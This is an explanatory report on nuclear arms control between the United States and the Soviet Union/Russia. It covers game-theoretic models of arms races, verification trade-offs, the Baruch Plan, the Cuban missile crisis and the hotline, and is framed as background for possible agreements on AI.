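# Nuclear Arms Control Between Rivals: Cold War Failures and Agreements, Today's Gaps, and What They Mean for AI Agreements

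## Nuclear arsenals, arms races and the purpose of arms control

Nuclear arms control means agreed limits on nuclear weapons, or on their use, between states that remain rivals. The United States and the Soviet Union (Russia after 1991) negotiated most of it. Their first attempt, a 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control, failed. From 1963 onward they reached agreements on nuclear tests, missile defences, missiles and deployed warheads. The last treaty limiting their long-range forces expired in February 2026. Newer technologies have renewed interest in this history. In *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, the historian Francis Gavin (2026) asks whether the way Washington and Moscow avoided nuclear war holds lessons for the United States and China.

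### The weapons and their numbers

A warhead is the nuclear explosive. A delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it to a target, and a launcher is the silo, truck or submarine tube that a missile leaves from. Counts of the three can differ widely. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the yearly estimate from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), lists 400 American land-based missiles with 800 warheads assigned to them. Only 400 of those warheads are on missiles, and the rest are in storage. The American submarine missile, Trident II, can carry up to eight warheads but carries four or five on average. Warheads on one missile that can each go to a different target are called MIRVs, for "multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles".

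Strategic weapons have the range to strike the rival's homeland. Non-strategic weapons, also called tactical weapons, are meant for use on a battlefield or within a region. The distinction depends more on the delivery vehicle and its mission than on the warhead. For example, the American B61-12 bomb has an adjustable yield of 0.3 to 50 kilotons. A kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons. The B61-12 counts as strategic when carried by a B-2 bomber and as non-strategic when carried by a fighter in Europe.

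The world total peaked in the mid-1980s at roughly 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet. In January 2026 nine states held about 12,187, by Kristensen and Korda's estimate. About 2,442 of these were retired and waiting to be dismantled. The other 9,745 were in military stockpiles: 4,012 deployed, meaning on missiles or at bases with operational forces, and 5,733 in central storage. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on high alert. The world total is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Military stockpiles grew by about 130 warheads over the year.

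### Deterrence and the first strike

Nuclear deterrence keeps a government from attacking by leading it to expect more harm from retaliation than it could gain from the attack. The threat of retaliation depends on having weapons that would survive a first strike, which here means an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces before they can launch. Strategists call the ability to retaliate after such an attack a second-strike capability. Submarines provide much of this capability because they are hard to find at sea.

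A missile's design can matter as much as the number of missiles. Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires all 100 missiles destroys 50 silos and has none left, while the victim still has 50. With eight warheads per missile, the attacker can target all 100 silos with 25 missiles and keep the other 75. The extra warheads therefore give a large advantage to whichever side fires first, even though neither side has added a missile.

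In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis explains that if striking first brings a large advantage and war looks likely, even a peaceful government may attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Its rival sees the preparations and readies its own strike. The economist Thomas Schelling called this "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Crisis stability is the absence of such pressure to strike first. The usual historical example of this pressure is the outbreak of the First World War, though Jervis notes that historians dispute how well it fits.

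### Two ways to miss an agreement

A coordination failure is an outcome worse for both sides than one they could have reached together. In 1903 a British army memorandum considered whether to build a railway near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. It compared three cases: Britain builds alone, Russia builds alone, or both build and end up poorer and no safer. It recommended building. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) points out that the memorandum never mentioned a fourth case, in which neither side builds.

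Game theory distinguishes two situations that can produce this result. In the tables below, a higher number is a better outcome, and A's number comes first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B limits arms | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits arms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building whether B limits its arms (4 rather than 3) or builds (2 rather than 1). B faces the same choice, so both build and get 2, although both would get 3 if they limited their arms. A promise to limit arms needs policing, because each side gains by breaking it even when it is certain that the other will keep it.

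Rivals can police an agreement when they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the two sides choose once a year, each responds to a discovered violation by building from then on, and each values a payoff next year at *w* times the same payoff this year. Keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. Cheating is worth 4 in the first year and 2 in every later one, for a total of 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating if *w* is at least one half. If cheating can go unnoticed for two years, the required weight rises to about 0.71, so slow detection can cause an agreement to fail that would otherwise have held.

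The stag hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they will catch a stag and eat well, but a hunter who doubts the others may run off after a rabbit.

| Stag hunt | B limits arms | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits arms** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here both sides prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, so neither wants to cheat on a partner who complies. Restraint can still fail, because the worst outcome for each side is to limit its arms while the other builds. Each therefore needs assurance that the other will limit too. Let *p* be A's estimate of the chance that B will limit its arms. Limiting is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so A should limit if *p* is above one half. If betrayal would be catastrophic, so that limiting while B builds is worth −8 instead of 1, A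 needs to be about 91% sure that B will limit before it is willing to do so itself.

Vulnerable nuclear forces cause roughly that change. Jervis holds that fear of being exploited is the strongest driver of the problem, and that states which can survive being cheated can risk trusting others. By similar reasoning, some American analysts concluded around 1960 that both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, an idea that sounded odd at the time.

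Governments cannot see each other's payoffs, so they rarely know whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Inspection helps in both, because it exposes cheating and triggers the penalty in the first and reassures a partner that was already willing to cooperate in the second. Jervis adds that even perfect inspection cannot show what the other government will want later, though it can give warning. Breaking a large bargain into small steps also helps, since each side then risks little at a time.

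Much of the distrust comes from the security dilemma, which Jervis defines this way: when a state tries to protect itself, it tends to make other states less safe. Before 1914, for example, any British navy large enough to protect the country's shipping could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. The dilemma is worse when a government cannot imagine that others fear it. In 1949 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, told senators that the NATO treaty was aimed only at armed aggression, and that any nation that felt threatened by it should recall the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them. By that reasoning, any Soviet objection was evidence of guilt. But governments can also mistake an aggressive state for an insecure one. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler's Germany was insecure and had limited grievances, and their conciliation helped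 bring on the war they wanted to avoid.

### What arms control is for

The most widely used definition of arms control, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009), comes from Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They argued that potential enemies share an interest in making an unwanted war less likely, limiting its scope and violence if it comes, and lowering the costs and risks of the arms competition. At about the same time, the strategist Donald Brennan proposed judging each measure by whether it reduces the hazards of existing weapons policy by more than the risk that the controls themselves introduce.

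None of this strictly requires fewer weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from the same period, says it is not even clear that the level of armament must fall. The two rivals in the silo example above would have less reason to fire first if they replaced their eight-warhead missiles with a larger number of single-warhead ones. This separates arms control from disarmament, which aims to get rid of the weapons themselves.

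The aims can also conflict. Deterrence rests on the damage that retaliation would do, so a measure that limits damage may weaken it. The standard example is missile defence, because a system too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike. That makes striking first look safer and gives the rival an obvious reason to build more missiles. Gavin writes that this reasoning, which accepts that both populations stay vulnerable, arguably provided the intellectual basis for the 1972 treaty on missile defences.

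Critics objected that the United States also wanted to deter attacks on its allies, and that if both superpowers were safe from a disarming strike, Moscow had little reason to believe Washington would start a nuclear war over West Berlin. Jervis answers that the risk of escalation still deters such attacks, because a limited war could become nuclear whatever the two leaderships intended. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, a local Soviet officer shot down an American spy plane against Moscow's wishes, and the incident convinced President Kennedy that the confrontation had become too dangerous to continue.

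This answer is uncomfortable because it makes the danger of accidents useful. Schelling went further in July 1961, when, as Gavin recounts, he advised Kennedy that any use of nuclear weapons over Berlin should aim to raise the Soviet leadership's sense of risk, with the destruction of targets incidental. The advice implied readiness for a demonstration strike on Soviet territory. Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, later objected that using three weapons might bring six in reply and then twelve, until one side decided to take the advantage of a full first strike. Gavin complains more broadly that Schelling recommended both stability and the deliberate manipulation of risk, and that American policy pursued both. That seems right, and it suggests a limit to what a shared interest in avoiding war can deliver, since two governments can have that interest while each still hopes to gain from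 the other's fear.

### The main agreements, 1963 to 2010

Parties have checked compliance with these agreements in several ways. National technical means are a state's own satellites, radars and other sensors, which observe from outside. On-site inspections are visits by inspectors from the other party or an international body to places that an agreement names or opens to them. In a data exchange, the parties regularly declare the number, type and location of the weapons that the agreement limits. Safeguards are the International Atomic Energy Agency's checks that civil nuclear material does not go into weapons.

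*Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a long move towards closer checking. The two 1972 agreements relied on national technical means alone. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (INF) let inspectors into missile bases, and the 1991 START I treaty came with a 74-page protocol on inspections. However, the paper's history gets two dates wrong. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)*, the 1979 SALT II treaty on strategic arms never entered into force; President Carter asked the Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, not in 1987, as NTI's *INF Treaty Text* records.

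New START, the last agreement in the table, expired without the United States replying to Russia's offer to keep observing its central limits informally (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Of the eleven agreements, only the 1963 test ban and the 1968 non-proliferation treaty are in force, and neither limits the size of the American or Russian arsenal.

| Agreement | Signed | What it limited | How parties checked it | Status in December 2026 |
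|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | 5 August 1963 | Banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water | National technical means | In force |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 1 July 1968 | Spread of nuclear weapons beyond the five states that had tested one before 1967 | Safeguards in states without nuclear weapons | In force |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 26 May 1972 | Two missile-defence sites a side, later one, with up to 100 interceptors each | National technical means | Ended after US withdrawal in 2002 |
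| SALT I Interim Agreement | 26 May 1972 | Froze numbers of launchers for long-range land-based and submarine missiles | National technical means | Expired in 1977 |
| SALT II | 18 June 1979 | 2,400 strategic delivery vehicles a side, falling to 2,250, with lower limits on those with MIRVs | National technical means | Never entered into force |
| INF Treaty | 8 December 1987 | Banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspections | Ended after US withdrawal on 2 August 2019 |
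| START I | 31 July 1991 | 1,600 strategic delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads a side | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspections, continuous monitoring at missile plants | Expired in December 2009 |
| START II | 3 January 1993 | 3,000 to 3,500 deployed strategic warheads a side | As START I, with added inspections | Never entered into force |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 24 September 1996 | All nuclear explosions | International sensor network; on-site inspections once in force | Not in force |
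| Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (Moscow Treaty) | 24 May 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads a side | No checks of its own | Ended when New START began in February 2011 |
| New START | 8 April 2010 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 800 launchers and bombers in all, and 1,550 deployed warheads a side | National technical means, data exchange, on-site inspections | Expired on 5 February 2026 |

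## Deciding whether an agreement is possible

When rivals fail to agree, they may have missed a deal that both would have accepted (a coordination failure), or no such deal may have existed, because the least that one government would accept was more than the other would ever give. The two cases look the same from outside, and each government has reason to blame the other. *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, published by Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one. Three American-Soviet failures to agree between 1946 and 1961 can help distinguish the two cases, because some of both governments' internal papers are now public.

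### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In January 1946 the United Nations created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose ways of controlling atomic energy. The United States, the only country with the bomb, began forming its policy through a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. David Lilienthal, head of a federal power agency, led the committee's consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 held that inspecting national atomic programmes would not be enough. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, a UN technical committee confirmed later that year that most of the steps needed for a peaceful reactor are also needed for a bomb. So an inspector at a legal plant would have to guess how its owners meant to use the product.

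The report therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. States could run only "safe" activities, such as power reactors using fuel that the Authority had "denatured" so that nobody could build a bomb from it. Violations would be easier to recognise, since a national enrichment plant would be illegal whatever its purpose. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the arrangement collapsed. However, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing fuel in this way is not technically possible.

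President Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted. The plan Baruch presented on 14 June 1946 kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private firms. It also called for swift punishment of violations, with no Security Council veto to protect an offender. The consultants had deliberately left enforcement out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*, a US Department of Energy history page.

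Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first agree to ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months. One committee would work on exchanging scientific information and another on ways to check compliance. Each state would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay.

The order of the steps was the hardest problem. Baruch's plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and dealt with the American bombs only late in the process. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that Moscow's only bargaining advantages were that Washington didn't know how far Soviet science had progressed or how much uranium the Soviets had. Washington was asking for both pieces of information before it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have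 stopped after the survey, having given up very little. Gromyko's order had the same fault in reverse. The United States would have lost its bombs within three months, quite possibly before any inspector could tell it whether the Soviet Union was building some.

The Security Council veto got more public attention but probably mattered less. Wallace and Acheson both saw that if a state broke the treaty, the others could respond as they chose, even by going to war, regardless of how the council voted.

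In the autumn the Soviet position shifted a little. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist advising the delegation, warned Moscow in October that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 7 November the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, suggested adding permanent international control with special inspection bodies to the Soviet position, and Stalin approved two days later, according to cables described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. The inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

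At the end of December the Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals. Ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe mistakenly place this vote in the Security Council.) In the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution to approve the commission's reports. It tested its own bomb in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November.

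### Open Skies, 1955

At a summit in Geneva on 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military installations and let each other's aircraft photograph them. The stated purpose of the proposal, known as Open Skies, was to reassure each side that the other was not preparing a surprise attack. It would not have limited any weapons. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, told Eisenhower almost at once that he considered the proposal a spying scheme.

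He had good grounds. Soviet officials could already learn much about the United States from published maps, newspapers and congressional hearings, so Washington would have learned far more from the exchange than Moscow. The United States also had many more bombers and bombs at the time, and the exchange would have shown its bomber crews where to find Soviet airfields and factories. US officials understood this. A 1963 paper for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that the main Soviet worry about inspection was military, since access to territory might reveal targets and make a strike on Soviet forces more effective.

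Photographs would also have exposed Soviet bluffing about the size of the bomber fleet. At an air show that same month, the Soviet air force reportedly flew the same few long-range bombers past Western observers more than once to make the fleet look larger. American officials could easily take a refusal of inspection as a sign that Moscow had something to hide, and it did, though it was partly hiding weakness.

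Eisenhower's government was preparing to take the photographs anyway. He had approved the U-2 spy plane in late 1954, and it began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956. He later told an interviewer that he had been sure Moscow would refuse Open Skies, which makes the proposal a doubtful example of a missed deal.

### The missile gap, 1957–1961

Soviet secrecy harmed both countries. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts had photographs of only a small part of the Soviet Union, so their forecasts relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet industry could build. Many politicians, including John F. Kennedy in his 1960 presidential campaign, warned of a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. The US government's National Intelligence Estimates record how that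 gap disappeared.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy) to 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number, from later evidence | About 4 |

Most of the last correction came from Corona, a satellite that returned its first film in August 1960. By the summer of 1961 it had photographed most of the suspected launch areas. By then the United States had more intercontinental missiles than the Soviet Union, and Kennedy had already speeded up the programmes that would widen its lead.

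Better information in 1958 might have spared both sides some of this spending, but Soviet leaders had a reason to withhold it. Their few launch pads were large, unprotected and slow to prepare for firing, so any photograph detailed enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. In September 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the White House aide Carl Kaysen outlined a surprise attack on the small Soviet force. Kennedy never ordered one, but Khrushchev could not have been sure that he wouldn't.

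### The least and the most inspection a deal can bear

Both Soviet refusals fit a general explanation from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). They argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why states fail to limit arms, because a state can prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect. The question is then why states so often refuse inspection.

Their model has a state A that monitors and a state B that might arm. In each period the two divide something they both want, and B can secretly invest in arms at a cost *k*. The investment succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability *τ*, which B can raise by admitting inspectors. B will not cheat in secret if

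*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*

*S* is the total value that the deal saves by avoiding arming or conflict, and it is the most that A can offer B for complying. The bracket is the chance that cheating is discovered, either because the new weapons appear or because A catches B first. *G* is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than after getting caught, and *δ* discounts the future. Raising *τ* raises the left-hand side, so there is a minimum level of detection that deters B from cheating, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

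Inspectors may also learn things that would help A in a war or an arms race. For the deal to last, A must prefer keeping it to exploiting what it has learned, and B must prefer keeping it to expelling the inspectors and arming openly. If those two alternatives are together worth more than everything the states have to divide, no offer can satisfy both. This sets a maximum level of openness, called the security requirement. A deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum level of openness does not exceed this maximum.

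A simplified example with invented numbers illustrates the range of detection levels that would allow an agreement. Suppose B gains 30 if it cheats undetected and loses 20 if A catches it. B expects no gain from cheating once 30(1 − *p*) − 20*p* is zero or less, so the chance of detection *p* must be at least 60%. A's satellites alone provide 30%. Keeping the deal is worth 12 to A, and each percentage point that inspections add to detection also gives A military information worth 0.3. If inspections add more than 40 points, A gains more from exploiting the information than from keeping the deal, so the chance of detection can be at most 70%. An agreement is therefore possible if the chance of detection is between 60% and 70%.

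Now suppose the same sites hold other military secrets, so that each added point is worth 0.6 to A. Inspections can then add only 20 points, which lowers the ceiling to 50% and leaves no acceptable level of inspection.

| Case | Detection needed | Safe ceiling with inspections | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few secrets at the sites | 60% | 70% | Deal with inspections |
| Many secrets at the sites | 60% | 50% | No deal |
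| Many secrets, but satellites alone detect 60% | 60% | Inspections unnecessary | Deal without inspections |
| Few secrets, but undetected cheating gains 80 | 80% | 70% | No deal |

The last row applies to bans, such as the ban on nuclear weapons that both 1946 plans aimed for. Coe and Vaynman reason that a limit of zero nuclear weapons needs more monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter much more when nobody else has any.

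The model also implies that if inspections revealed nothing of military value, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The two sides could then accept perfect monitoring, so A would see B arming at once and could respond exactly as it would have without the deal. Neither side would lose any security by signing, and both would save money. This assumes that both governments know every number in the model and are unsure only about whether B is secretly arming. American and Soviet leaders in the 1940s and 1950s knew very few of those numbers.

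### Evidence from Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three groups of cases, one of which is Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, and the United States took this as evidence of hidden weapons. Almost all the obstruction happened at sites tied to Saddam Hussein's personal safety, such as his palaces and the offices of a security service that hid weapons programmes and guarded him. At the time, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. Recordings of Saddam's meetings show officials discussing whether a request from the inspectors would endanger the regime.

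Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or aircraft. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could check whether countries kept to the limits. Factories that made civilian aircraft could switch to bombers, so checking a limit on bombers would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections, partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Britain was an open democracy, but it had a weakness to hide, much as the Soviet Union did in 1955.

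For the Cold War, Coe and Vaynman quote a 1951 CIA report which recognised that freer inspection would make it harder for the Soviets to conceal things but would also expose more American secrets. They then compare the failed 1964 proposal to freeze missile forces with the successful 1972 SALT I agreement, and attribute the difference to better satellites. This comparison is weaker than the Iraqi one, because Moscow had another reason to refuse in 1964. A freeze then would have locked in a large American lead, which had mostly disappeared by 1972.

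The three arms races Coe and Vaynman chose account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, but we can't infer from that share how much arming the trade-off caused. The Iraqi evidence shows that an innocent state can have good reasons to refuse inspection, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating unless the inspectors could have learned nothing else of value.

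### Why governments wait

Inspection is easier to arrange before either side has weapons to hide, but governments rarely agree limits that early. The political scientist Justin Key Canfil blames secrecy in *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019), a working paper he revised in May 2026. He argues that the leader in a new technology keeps its work secret so that rivals cannot copy it, but secrecy on both sides hides how quickly the rivals are catching up. By the time the leader finds out, the technology is already emerging or in use and is no longer easy to limit. In his account, early control appeals only to unusually far-sighted governments that suspect their lead will be short. Canfil sets out the argument in a formal model and tests it on weather weapons, deep-sea launch systems and a dataset of early agreements since 1850. His 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* takes up the same question, and Perry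 World House cites it for a related obstacle, the wish to keep options open while a technology is new.

The atomic bomb fits this account well. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime science, advised the secretary of war that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted to share scientific information and set up international inspection. General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked both the industry and the high-grade uranium to build a bomb quickly. Most policymakers shared his confidence, Zaidi and Dafoe find, and few looked more than a decade ahead. A government has little reason to bargain away a monopoly it expects to last, but this one ended after four years.

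### Was international control attainable in 1946?

Some of the record suggests that the two sides missed a chance for agreement. In December 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes took a fairly flexible plan to Moscow that allowed work on one stage of control to begin before the previous stage was complete, and Stalin agreed to the UN commission. The commission's technical committee found no scientific reason to think effective control impossible, though it did not consider the politics. The cables of November 1946 show Stalin accepting inspection, at least on paper. Wu faults Washington for relying too heavily on a technical plan and too little on what the Soviet Union needed. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. That would fit the argument of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* that the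 uncertainty created by a change of leader can make arms control possible, as New Books Network summarizes it.

There is a stronger case that agreement was out of reach. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, and he opposed foreign inspection missions on Soviet soil. He approved inspection bodies in November 1946, but this conceded little because he kept a veto over their work. Many officials in Washington wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the Truman administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating for propaganda, as Moscow did. They think the talks failed for many reasons, each sufficient on its own, so better diplomacy would probably not have saved them.

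That seems right for the two governments as they were, but it does not settle why they failed to agree. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his bomb. The Wilson Center quotes him as adding that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons". If that was Stalin's main reason, each leader refused partly because he expected the other to refuse, as in the stag hunt. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever Truman did, no terms would have been enough. An offer to dismantle American bombs in step with the survey of Soviet uranium would have been a way to find out, but neither government made one.

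## Opening channels to prevent accidental war

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had no agreement limiting nuclear weapons, and their leaders had no quick way to reach each other. The second problem was easier to solve because a hotline or a notice of a missile test doesn't require either side to give up weapons or admit inspectors. Even a government that refuses inspection can accept such steps, which diplomats call confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, distinguishes these measures from arms control and includes the channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 among them.

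### The Cuban missile crisis, 1962

In mid-October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. He and Khrushchev then exchanged letters, mostly through their embassies.

In his letter of 26 October, Khrushchev suggested resolving the crisis with a deal in which Soviet ships would carry no more arms to Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. According to the *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), a messenger brought the letter to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. (9:43 a.m. in Washington). The embassy had to translate it before sending it on. Another copy of the telegram, *Khrushchev to Kennedy* (1962), carries a note that it went to the White House at 9:15 that evening,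 about eleven and a half hours after the letter was delivered. Soviet messages were no quicker. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled in his memoirs that a Western Union messenger collected the embassy's coded cables by bicycle.

On the morning of 27 October, before Kennedy had answered, Moscow radio broadcast a second letter that also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers spent part of the day trying to work out when Khrushchev had sent each message and whether he was still in control.

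Meanwhile, military incidents were happening faster than the leaders could explain them. Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010) recounts that on the same day an American U-2 strayed over Soviet territory, ran out of fuel and glided back to Alaska. The next day Khrushchev asked Kennedy whether Soviet forces could easily have mistaken such a plane for a nuclear bomber. The US Navy also dropped grenade-sized depth charges to signal a Soviet submarine to surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of these signals, but Soviet submarine officers later said they never received it.

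They also knew little about the forces on the island. The National Security Archive (2013) counts almost 43,000 Soviet troops there, several times the American estimate, and 98 tactical nuclear warheads. US intelligence detected none of the warheads. In a memorandum of 2 November, General Maxwell Taylor, the senior American military officer, called the invasion plans "adequate and feasible" provided that neither side used battlefield nuclear weapons (National Security Archive, *The Pentagon during the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

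Historians still dispute whether Soviet commanders in Cuba had permission to fire those weapons without asking Moscow. The defence minister never signed a draft order allowing it, but some veterans said he had given permission orally. On 27 October Moscow sent a cable forbidding it.

A faster link would have helped with the submarine signals and the stray plane, but it would not have revealed the tactical warheads, because Moscow was hiding them. It would also have delivered misleading messages sooner, such as Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, which told Kennedy that his conclusions about offensive weapons in Cuba were "groundless".

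The settlement came through a private conversation on the evening of 27 October between Dobrynin and Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother. According to Dobrynin's report, *Cable, Ambassador Dobrynin to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, Meeting with Robert Kennedy* (1962), Kennedy said the United States would end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba if Moscow stopped work on the bases and made the weapons unusable under international control.

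Dobrynin asked about the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy replied that the president could remove them in four or five months but could not say so publicly, because a unilateral announcement would severely divide NATO. He asked for an answer within a day and gave Dobrynin the number of a direct telephone line to the White House.

The next day Gromyko told Dobrynin to pass on that a favourable answer would come by radio (*Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko's Instructions to the USSR Ambassador to the USA*, 1962). Kennedy replied to the broadcast before the official text had reached him (*Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev*, 1962). Two days later Robert Kennedy confirmed the understanding on Turkey but would not put it in writing (*Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the US Dobrynin*, 1962). So both leaders relied on public broadcasts for speed, and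 the private channel mattered mainly because its secrecy let the president make a concession he was unwilling to make openly.

### The hotline

In December 1962 the United States proposed a permanent link between Washington and Moscow for military crises that moved too fast for ordinary diplomacy. The two governments signed the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963) on 20 June, a few weeks before the test ban. The link, a pair of teleprinters, began working on 30 August. It was never a red telephone, as DW's *Ukraine war* points out.

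An operator in Washington typed a message in English, and a machine encoded it. The message travelled by cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow, where a machine decoded and printed it. Moscow sent its messages in Russian, and each government translated what it received. If the cable failed, operators could switch to a radio circuit through Tangier. Each side made the coding tapes for the messages it sent and gave copies to the other side's embassy in its own capital.

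In the memorandum, each government promised to keep its end of the link running and to deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government. Neither leader was required to send messages or answer them.

During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington used the hotline to explain the movements of its fleet in the Mediterranean. But *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) also quotes a message in which the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned that events "may bring us into a clash". President Carter later said he had used the hotline for his toughest message to Moscow. Miller concludes that states can use it for whatever they like, including threats and deception, but still thinks it worth having as insurance.

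One purpose of the hotline was to help stop a nuclear war that had already begun, but it was poorly built for this. It gained satellite circuits in 1978 and fax machines in 1986, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984). Even so, specialists cited by Miller doubted that it would survive anything but the most limited nuclear exchange.

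### Reporting accidents, incidents and launches

Four later agreements added duties to report particular events.

| Agreement | What each side must report | Channel | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing specified | Direct link between heads of government | No deadline for sending or answering |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Unexplained incidents with a possible nuclear detonation; unidentified objects on warning systems, or interference with those systems, if either could create a risk of war | Mainly the hotline | Immediately |
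| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Planned missile launches that leave national territory in the other side's direction | Any suitable channel; the risk reduction centres from 1988 | In advance |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Planned actions that endanger ships or aircraft | Notices to mariners and airmen | Usually three to five days ahead |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, 1972 | Incidents between the two navies | Naval attachés in the two capitals | No fixed deadline |
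| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Whatever other agreements assign to the centres | Linked centres in Washington and Moscow | As those agreements require |
| Launch notifications, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area of every long-range land-based or submarine ballistic missile launch | Risk reduction centres | At least 24 hours ahead |

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) also commits a government whose weapon is involved in an accident to try to make the weapon harmless. The duty to report an event depends partly on that government's judgement of whether it could lead to war, so a government embarrassed by an event could choose not to report it.

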